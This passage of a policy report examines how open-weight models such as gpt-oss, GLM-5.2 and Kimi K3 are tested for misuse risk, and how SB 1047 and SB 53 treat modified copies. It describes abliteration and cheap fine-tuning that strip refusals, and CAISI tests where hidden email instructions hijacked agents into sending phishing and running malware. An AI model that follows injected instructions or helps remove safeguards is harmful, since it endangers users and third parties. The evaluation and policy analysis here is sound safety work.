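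The researchers also admit that they may not have reached the model's full potential. They used a fairly small set of training data and did not try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. They tried several other ways to improve the cyber model, but none added more than four points. This is good evidence that they had not missed an easy improvement, but weaker evidence of what a larger project could do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI had told METR to consider an attacker with fewer resources, so the review did not cover this case.

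The objection about tools is stronger. The biology model had a browser but none of the specialist software that NIST's draft suggests, such as programs for analyzing DNA. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues mention research in which a scaffold that divides the work among several copies of a model did better than a simple one. OpenAI says its cyber results are probably lower bounds. It also notes that gpt-oss accepts only text, which makes it less useful in a laboratory where people need help with what they can see. Someone could easily reduce that limitation by having another model describe a photograph and passing the description to gpt-oss.

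OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much capability later tools might add, or a safety margin to cover it. This is the most serious omission in the biology assessment because o3 was so close to High. Adding a browser alone raised the tacit knowledge score by more than eight points.

### Since the release

People have continued to adapt gpt-oss. OpenAI published variants called gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes as the original models. The heise online article *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* describes them as safety classification models that companies can adapt to their own requirements. Other people have connected the original models to new tools, such as the paper-search tools in the *MuninAI* experiments.

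The models OpenAI used for comparison in August 2025 are now badly out of date. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, by the nonprofit SaferAI. On cyber and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two leading closed models. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. A developer repeating OpenAI's comparison today would therefore be comparing its model against a much higher baseline.

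Closed models have advanced further. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Thirteen months earlier, no model in OpenAI's tests could complete an easy simulated attack unaided. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six or seven months behind in cyber skills. If that gap holds, an open model could reach Astra's level in the spring of 2027.

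Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. They called for ways to prevent users from fine-tuning models for harmful tasks, and for investment in defenses across society. Such fine-tuning has proved difficult to prevent. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines defenses that a developer can build into a model before publishing its weights. It counts a defense as successful if an attacker cannot get a model that both complies with harmful requests and remains generally capable. It finds that these defenses weaken as the attacker continues training.

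When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI called its reviewed method a step toward new safety standards for open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues note that the 2024 reports from Google on Gemma and Meta on Llama 3 instead estimated harm by how often the released model refused unsafe requests. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight release they knew of with a reported test of this kind, and no other US developer seems to have published one since. Some companies may have run such tests privately. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which can describe how a company intends to test its models but do not replace the test results.

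Cost is one likely reason, since OpenAI used its own advanced training system and specialist data that smaller developers do not have. But the gpt-oss results suggest that a cheaper test would be worthwhile, because removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology. Outside researchers can also do some of this testing after a release. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common framework for testing how well models' safeguards survive fine-tuning and other tampering.

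## Federal policy and testing of open-weight models since 2025

Few developers have published tests of modified models, so outsiders depend largely on the government for such evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2025, has published at least five evaluations of open-weight models. Each covered a Chinese company's models, and CAISI appears to have tested only the versions their developers released.

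### A new name and new priorities

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name change on June 3, 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept working on dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also looks for backdoors in foreign models. The list does not include what other people might do to a model after its release.

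The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It encouraged open-weight models and left each developer to decide whether to publish its models' weights. It also directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI was also to assess how widely people use foreign AI and what security weaknesses it has.

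NTIA had wanted the government to monitor open weights from any country to decide whether to restrict them. But CAISI's published work mainly compares Chinese models with American ones, and the announcement of its first evaluation was openly political, with Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements are still useful because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

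President Trump has since ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and the center changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). All five evaluations appeared under the name CAISI. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described NASA's rush to comply with the order.

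### Five evaluations

| Model and publication date | Compared with | Tools or scaffold | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Agents in a simulated environment, for the hijacking tests | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, the DeepSeek models | Methods of the DeepSeek evaluation | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
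| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | ReAct agent | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro | ReAct agent | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading US closed models, GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Halfway through an attack, on average |

OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos. ReAct is a simple scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.

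The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks. Some tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and downloaded and ran malware in a simulation. CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

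The hijacking result matters to a business that connects a model to its email, because the business does not want to weaken the model and would be harmed if someone else took control of it. The jailbreak result is less useful for assessing misuse by criminals, because they can also train American open models to stop refusing requests.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives scores that allow a comparison with open models already in circulation, which was one of NTIA's three conditions. In cybersecurity, the result depends on the benchmark. Kimi scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, ahead of gpt-oss (42.2) and DeepSeek V3.1 (36.7), but its 40.0 on Cybench only matched V3.1 and was well below gpt-oss (49.5). A month after release, Kimi had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.

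CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why outside measurement helps. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, including two that were not public, and put the lag at eight months. On a combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The gap varied widely between fields. Both models scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

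GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, came closer to the leading models in cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

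Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, where it scored 32%, and on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

One success in ten is worrying for an open model because its users can keep trying. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

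### Tests of the released versions only

CAISI states in its GLM-5.2 assessment that it did not test any model with the built-in safeguards removed. It also mentions abliteration, a way to remove refusals without retraining by finding the pattern in a model's internal calculations that accompanies refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. CAISI acknowledges that anyone hosting GLM-5.2 can get around the model's safeguards, and it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI's summaries of the other four evaluations do not mention fine-tuned or abliterated versions.

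This omission probably did not distort the cybersecurity results much. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Removing refusals would therefore have added little to their scores on such tasks, as with gpt-oss, though further training on hacking exercises might have added more.

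CAISI's testing of GLM-5.2 leaves a serious gap in biology. CAISI asked the model sensitive questions, and it answered more of them than US models did but fewer than other Chinese models did. The test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so it does not show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone who had removed its refusals. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed how large the effect of removing refusals can be.

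CAISI made some effort to get the best performance from the models. For the capability tests, it used versions of the closed US models without their usual filters. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended, and used a prompt from Z.ai for mathematics. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. If the wording of a prompt can change scores that much, a scaffold designed for the model could change them more.

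CAISI instead gave every model the same scaffold and computing budget. For the hacking challenges, each model could use up to a million "weighted tokens" per task. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and CAISI counts written tokens in full but discounts those the model reads. These limits allow a fair estimate of how far one country's models trail another's, but they are less suitable for estimating what a determined attacker could do with a better scaffold and more time.

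Speed is a reasonable defense of this approach. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. It published its Kimi K3 results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights were due to be released. A project like OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning would have taken much longer. But removing a model's refusals takes little time or money, so CAISI could have published two scores for GLM-5.2, one for the released version and one without refusals, and left more extensive training for a later report.

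CAISI may already do more in private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, and ExecutiveGov reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Those arrangements help most with closed models, because CAISI could reduce or remove an open model's safeguards without the developer's help.

CAISI's choice of baseline also limits what the evaluations show about marginal risk. Measuring how many months a model lags behind the best closed model helps officials judge how much warning they have, as NTIA wanted. It does not show how much more a criminal could do with the new model than with a search engine and last year's open models. The comparisons with gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 partly show this, but CAISI tested those models unmodified too.

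### Newer guidance on evaluation

AI 800-1 remains a draft. On January 30, 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, which explains how to choose automated benchmarks for language models and agents, run them and report the results. Its intended readers include companies that adopt or test other people's models, so it is relevant to people who modify models as well as to the original developers.

One response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, objects that the draft treats evaluation as a one-time task and does not discuss how often to repeat a test or what should prompt a new one, such as fine-tuning or a changed scaffold. This is a fair criticism for open-weight models. For example, a hospital that downloads a model, trains it on medical notes and connects it to patient records needs to know whether the published scores still apply to its version.

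In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes that includes the United States, built on AI 800-2 with guidance on elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to always score answers the same way, but to decide how strictly to standardize prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. To find out what a model can do, they may need to adjust the prompts for that model, and they should record each change and its effect.

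That distinction would help readers of CAISI's reports, which give scores for models tested under the same conditions. A second set of scores, using the best scaffold found for each model, would be closer to what people who modify the models can achieve. The NAAIMES document does not explain how to produce such scores for agents. It leaves scaffold design to other guidance, including AI 800-2, and does not cover attacks on safeguards or studies of human uplift.

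NIST's latest draft, SP 2400-801, published in November, is about uplift. Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who do not, so they can measure marginal risk directly. For an open-weight model, the first group should have a version with the refusals removed, along with the tools that real users would connect to it. Otherwise the study would repeat, at greater expense, the error of testing only the released model.

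### The voluntary review and its unpublished terms

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, though it notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

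CAISI needed 22 days to test GLM-5.2, which suggests that 30 days would be enough for a useful test of an open-weight model. But under the planned exemption for American open models that Hess described, OpenAI could release a successor to gpt-oss without federal review, even though the government would examine a closed model of similar ability.

The exemption has a commercial rationale. American open models compete with cheap Chinese ones, whose developers don't have to wait for the US government, and a small developer could lose customers during a month's delay. But the exemption is backwards as risk management, because a check before release is most useful when the release cannot be undone.

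The government has not published the framework's terms, and The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the exemption or see how the framework defines an open model or treats modified versions. For example, if a company fine-tunes an exempt open model until it is much better at finding software flaws, then sells access to it through an API, the government might regard it as a new closed model that should go through review, or as a version of the exempt one.

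It is also unclear who will run the reviews. CAISI has a role in the framework, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in October that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

### Bills in Congress and state laws

Members of Congress had proposed three major frontier AI bills by early December 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. For open-weight models, that power would be most useful before the weights are published.

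Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which suits open weights because copying cannot be prevented after release. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set binding safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such liability is hard to assign when someone else has fine-tuned the model, because the harmful action might come from the original training, the later changes or both. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and weights published in the meantime would remain available.

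None of the three would override state laws that require more of developers, though others in Washington have tried to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so California's SB 53 remains in force and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect.

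## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its rules for derivatives

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which went further on modified models than any of the federal texts. It would have required the developer of a very large model to take reasonable care over what the model, and copies altered by others, might do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The bill still matters because it defined what counts as a modified copy and who is responsible for it, which NTIA and NIST had not done.

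State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended SB 1047 several times, so many descriptions fit only an earlier version. The enrolled bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contains the final text that both houses passed.

### Covered models

The bill applied to "covered models", those whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, from July 2024, estimates that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million at the time. Llama 3.1 405B, then the most powerful open-weight model, had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have applied to it or to anything people made from it.

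The duties fell on the "developer", meaning whoever first trained a covered model or fine-tuned one heavily enough to create a new covered model.

### Four kinds of derivative

A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

1. **An unmodified copy.** An earlier version of the bill exempted derivatives from most duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noticed that a developer could copy its own model to other hardware and claim the exemption, so the committee made developers responsible for both.
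2. **A copy changed after training by means other than fine-tuning.** The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights by exposing the model to more data. Abliteration would probably belong here, since it needs no further training.
3. **A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations.** The text adds a condition about cost, which causes a problem described below.
4. **A copy combined with other software.** A model in a scaffold with a browser and a code interpreter would qualify.

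The bill also defined "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, removing safeguards and giving the model tools or data. It therefore counted adding tools as modifying a model, a point Executive Order 14110 had left unclear.

SB 1047 limited how much fine-tuning a model could undergo and still count as a derivative, but it set no such limit on adding tools. If a company spent $50 million building software around someone else's model, the result would still be a derivative, and the original developer would have duties for it.

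### When responsibility passed to the modifier

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, trains a much larger model than before, using 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million, and publishes the weights. Alder, another invented company, fine-tunes a copy on medical records.

If Alder uses 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $20 million, it stays below the computing threshold. Its version is a derivative of Larch's model, so Larch's duties extend to that version and Alder has no duties as a developer. If Alder uses 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $40 million, it becomes the developer of a new covered model and must do its own testing and planning.

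An earlier version of the bill set the limit at 25% of the computing used to train the original model. For Larch's model that would have been 5 × 10^25 operations, so even Alder's larger project would have remained Larch's responsibility. The later version's fixed number was easier to apply because Alder would not have needed to find out how much computing Larch had used.

A modifier would also have had to spend more than $10 million to count as a developer. Wiener added this minimum in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the minimum would have protected smaller fine-tuners permanently because no agency could have changed it. A state agency could, however, have changed the computing thresholds from 2027.

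The same amendment seems to have introduced a mistake. Read literally, the third kind of derivative includes only copies whose fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $200 to remove its refusals would not count as a derivative, although an abliterated copy would. The June version had no such condition, and supporters did not read the bill this way. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuning below $10 million.

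A court might have agreed with Mowshowitz, since the bill called for a liberal reading and the duty to test for modifications applied regardless of cost. But hostile fine-tuning is usually cheap, so the error affected the cases that matter most for open weights.

The Assembly committee had a different concern about the threshold. It doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used almost a third of the original computing power. By the committee's rough figures, GPT-4's training data was 13 trillion tokens, while a model's behavior could begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as much. A developer could easily test the effects of fine-tuning on that scale, but could hardly explore everything that a $30 million fine-tuning project might do.

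### What a developer would have had to show

Before training, Larch would have had to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". The protocol would also have had to cover the possibility that someone would use the model to modify models or create new ones.

The tests concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before release, the bill would have required Larch to assess whether its model could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Larch could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the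 model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Larch would have had to show that it had tested for the modifications a careful developer would expect, but not that every possible altered copy was safe. For open weights, those modifications must include the removal of refusals. Tests like those OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss would have been good evidence of care. A developer that had tested only the published version would have struggled to defend itself.

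The bill did not specify how much fine-tuning developers should try in their tests or which tools they should add. It required developers to consider guidance from NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, so the advice on elicitation in AI 800-1 could have influenced how a court judged a developer's tests. An earlier, more specific version called for a reasonable margin of safety and for tests that included modifications by outside experts trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities. Legislators removed both provisions in June, though they would have been useful for open weights.

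Larch would also have had to publish its protocol, with redactions, and pay for an independent audit every year from 2026. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's main provisions. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, which would be $20 million for Larch, and 30% for later violations. A court could also award damages.

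The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability for a developer's violation to people in exchange for access to its products. Larch therefore could not have used its license to make Alder liable, as a condition of downloading the weights, for Larch's failure to test them.

### Copies outside the developer's control

The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and every copy and derivative "controlled by a developer". According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a developer does not control copies of released weights that other people use. Larch would have had to be able to switch off its own servers, but not Alder's.

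Many critics understood the bill differently. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that a "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would fear losing the models they built on. The AI Alliance, quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), similarly objected that developers no longer control a model once a third party has downloaded it. The June version left some doubt because it limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control but did not clearly apply that limit to the covered model itself. The enrolled text applies the limit to both. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among the provisions that opponents misrepresented.

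The exemption made the bill workable for open-weight developers, but it left the public with little protection after a release. The bill still required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. This requirement might have stopped a few big users of Larch's weights, but not a gang with its own hardware. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, acknowledged that uncontrolled copies could be a serious problem if a model needed to be shut down.

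### The baseline for harm

Wiener wanted the bill to focus on marginal risk. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), he described this as risk that goes significantly beyond what tools like Google already allow. The enrolled text does not use the term, but it excludes three kinds of harm:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model or its derivatives
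- harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do harm
- harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing a model.

The first exclusion partly avoids the rising baseline problem. Instructions available only from another covered model would not count as publicly available, so the developer of one very large open model could not cite another as a public source. Smaller models outside the bill would still count as sources of public information. Calvin explains that the words "ordinary person" were meant to keep the exclusion narrow. A model that pieced together a biological weapon from obscure virology papers would still cause a critical harm, even though the papers were public.

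The third exclusion makes the rising baseline relevant again. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges will ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Suppose a gang uses Larch's model to attack a power grid when an equally capable open model was already available. Larch could argue that the gang would otherwise have used the older model.

### The argument over other people's changes

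Opponents argued that no developer can foresee everything others will do with its model. In an August 8 letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They objected in particular to the duty to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) gave the example of someone fine-tuning a model on chemical or nuclear weapons data that the original developer never had. The Chamber compared the developer to an engine maker held responsible for every vehicle that others build with its engine. It concluded that SB 1047 would rule out open releases of large models.

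Rep. Zoe Lofgren, quoted in Reason, agreed and predicted that developers would respond to the bill by no longer releasing open models. Members of Congress also wrote to the speaker of the Assembly, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, that the necessary evaluations were badly underdeveloped and that people in other states could still release derivatives. Li worried about universities, where students learn by studying open-weight models. The bill imposed no duties on those students, but they would have had fewer models to study if companies had stopped releasing them.

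The main argument for the duty is that only the original developer can test a model's altered versions while it can still withhold them. A criminal who fine-tunes the model has no interest in testing it for safety, and a small company like Alder may not know how. Wiener emphasized that developers of open and closed models would have the same duty to test, and would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) noted in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill did not make companies strictly liable even for a catastrophe.

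Wiener's amendments met several of the objections. The table compares the bill before the June changes with the version that passed:

| Subject | Before June 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Fine-tuning that shifts responsibility | More than 25% of original computing | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |
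| Baseline | Harm significantly more difficult without a covered model | Three exclusions, including for publicly accessible information |
| Tests of modifications | Include changes by outside experts, with a margin for safety | Assess the risks of modifications |
| Shutdown | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, with a confusing exception for some licenses | Copies the developer controls |

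The most important change was the move to reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law. It requires a developer to do what a sensible developer would have done, so an unforeseeable modification would not by itself make the developer liable. In the Chamber's example, Larch should have tried fine-tuning its model on public scientific data, but it could hardly have tested the effect of secret weapons data. The Chamber was therefore wrong to describe liability as automatic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters considered the worries about open source largely resolved.

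Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still opposed the bill after it passed, and the bill did leave some uncertainty. The Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not rule out a catastrophe caused by someone else's changes. Understanding AI had raised a similar question in July. People can turn trucks into bombs, but trucks are so useful that nobody thinks their makers should have to guarantee this will never happen. It was unclear whether Meta could defend itself by citing an open model's benefits, such as helping to find security flaws, and cautious lawyers might have advised against release.

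The bill was meant to stop some releases. If Larch's tests showed that a week of cheap fine-tuning could make its model capable of shutting down a power grid, the bill would very likely have prohibited Larch from publishing it. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, the company should have been stopped. That argument is persuasive when the developer has found a danger, or could easily have found it, but less so when the developer withholds a model only because its lawyers can't predict how a court would rule.

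The original developer should be responsible for modifications that it could cheaply reproduce before release, such as removing refusals or adding common tools. It is much less able to anticipate a $20 million project by another company with its own data. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for both and relied on the reasonable care standard to distinguish them. A much lower fine-tuning threshold would have given open-weight developers more certainty without excusing them from the most important tests.

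### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The message does not mention derivatives or open models.

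The point about size applies to open weights too, since someone could fine-tune a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations for dangerous work in biology without the bill applying. The point about setting is less convincing, because a developer that publishes weights does not know where people will use them and so cannot limit its tests to the settings it expects.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He cited the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was then developing, which included AI 800-1. He then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. New York's legislature included a clause on testing for modifications in the first version of its RAISE Act. California's next attempt, SB 53, was narrower. It relied mainly on transparency, as the Assembly Committee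 on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained.

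## California's SB 53

On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026. Legislators left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its rules for derivatives and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. SB 53 instead requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage severe risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

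The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no section on open-weight models. A few of its definitions determine how it treats fine-tuning, added tools and the baseline for risk. Their wording also matters outside California because, as Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports, SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

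### Who must do what

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that the law applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

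| Duty | Large frontier developer | Other frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts and risk assessments | Basic facts |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, normally every three months | No |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
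| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | None |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its decisions about release. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

Every frontier developer lists basic facts in its transparency report, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may publish the report at the same time as the model. If they do this with an open-weight model and readers then find a serious mistake in the report, it will be too late to withhold the weights.

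Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they describe and justify what they removed. A company that has trained its model to help with weapons would have good reason to withhold the method, but it could still publish the scores.

### The risks that count

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

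- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight considerably narrows the law's coverage of cyberattacks. If a gang directs every step of an attack and uses a model only for advice, the gang arguably provides the oversight, and even an attack that causes a billion dollars in damage might not count. The attack would count if the gang put the same model in a scaffold and let it attack on its own. A developer that tests an open-weight model only in a chat window would therefore not test for the kind of cyberattack the law covers.

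### Deployment includes modification

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as giving a third party access to it "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights allows all of these, so it counts as deployment. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it does not count, which lets a company send weights to outside testers before it publishes a report.

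Since catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment, the two definitions together seem to cover the danger from altered copies. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has $600 million in revenue and publishes a model that it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. On this broad reading, Larch must consider what could happen once someone trains away the model's refusals. That risk is foreseeable, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that people can easily alter open models and use them for harm. An altered copy also remains a frontier model, because more than 10^26 operations went into training it.

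On a narrower reading, the law only requires developers to describe the tests they choose to run. Larch must publish how it "approaches" its thresholds and assessments, but no provision requires it to fine-tune the model or add tools first. SB 1047 would have required developers to describe how they tested for modifications, but legislators left that requirement out of SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosures among the provisions they removed. The word "modification" still has a purpose on this reading, because it confirms that a developer who publishes weights must also publish a transparency report.

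The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked legislators to make clear in the bill that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The final law has no such exemption. It can therefore still be read as extending a developer's obligations to those models, but the omission is only weak evidence for that reading, since legislators may have thought the exemption unnecessary in a law about disclosure.

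The broad reading is probably right about which risks count, and the narrow reading is probably right about how developers must test for them. Larch could meet its duty to have a framework by writing and following one under which it tests only the version it will publish.

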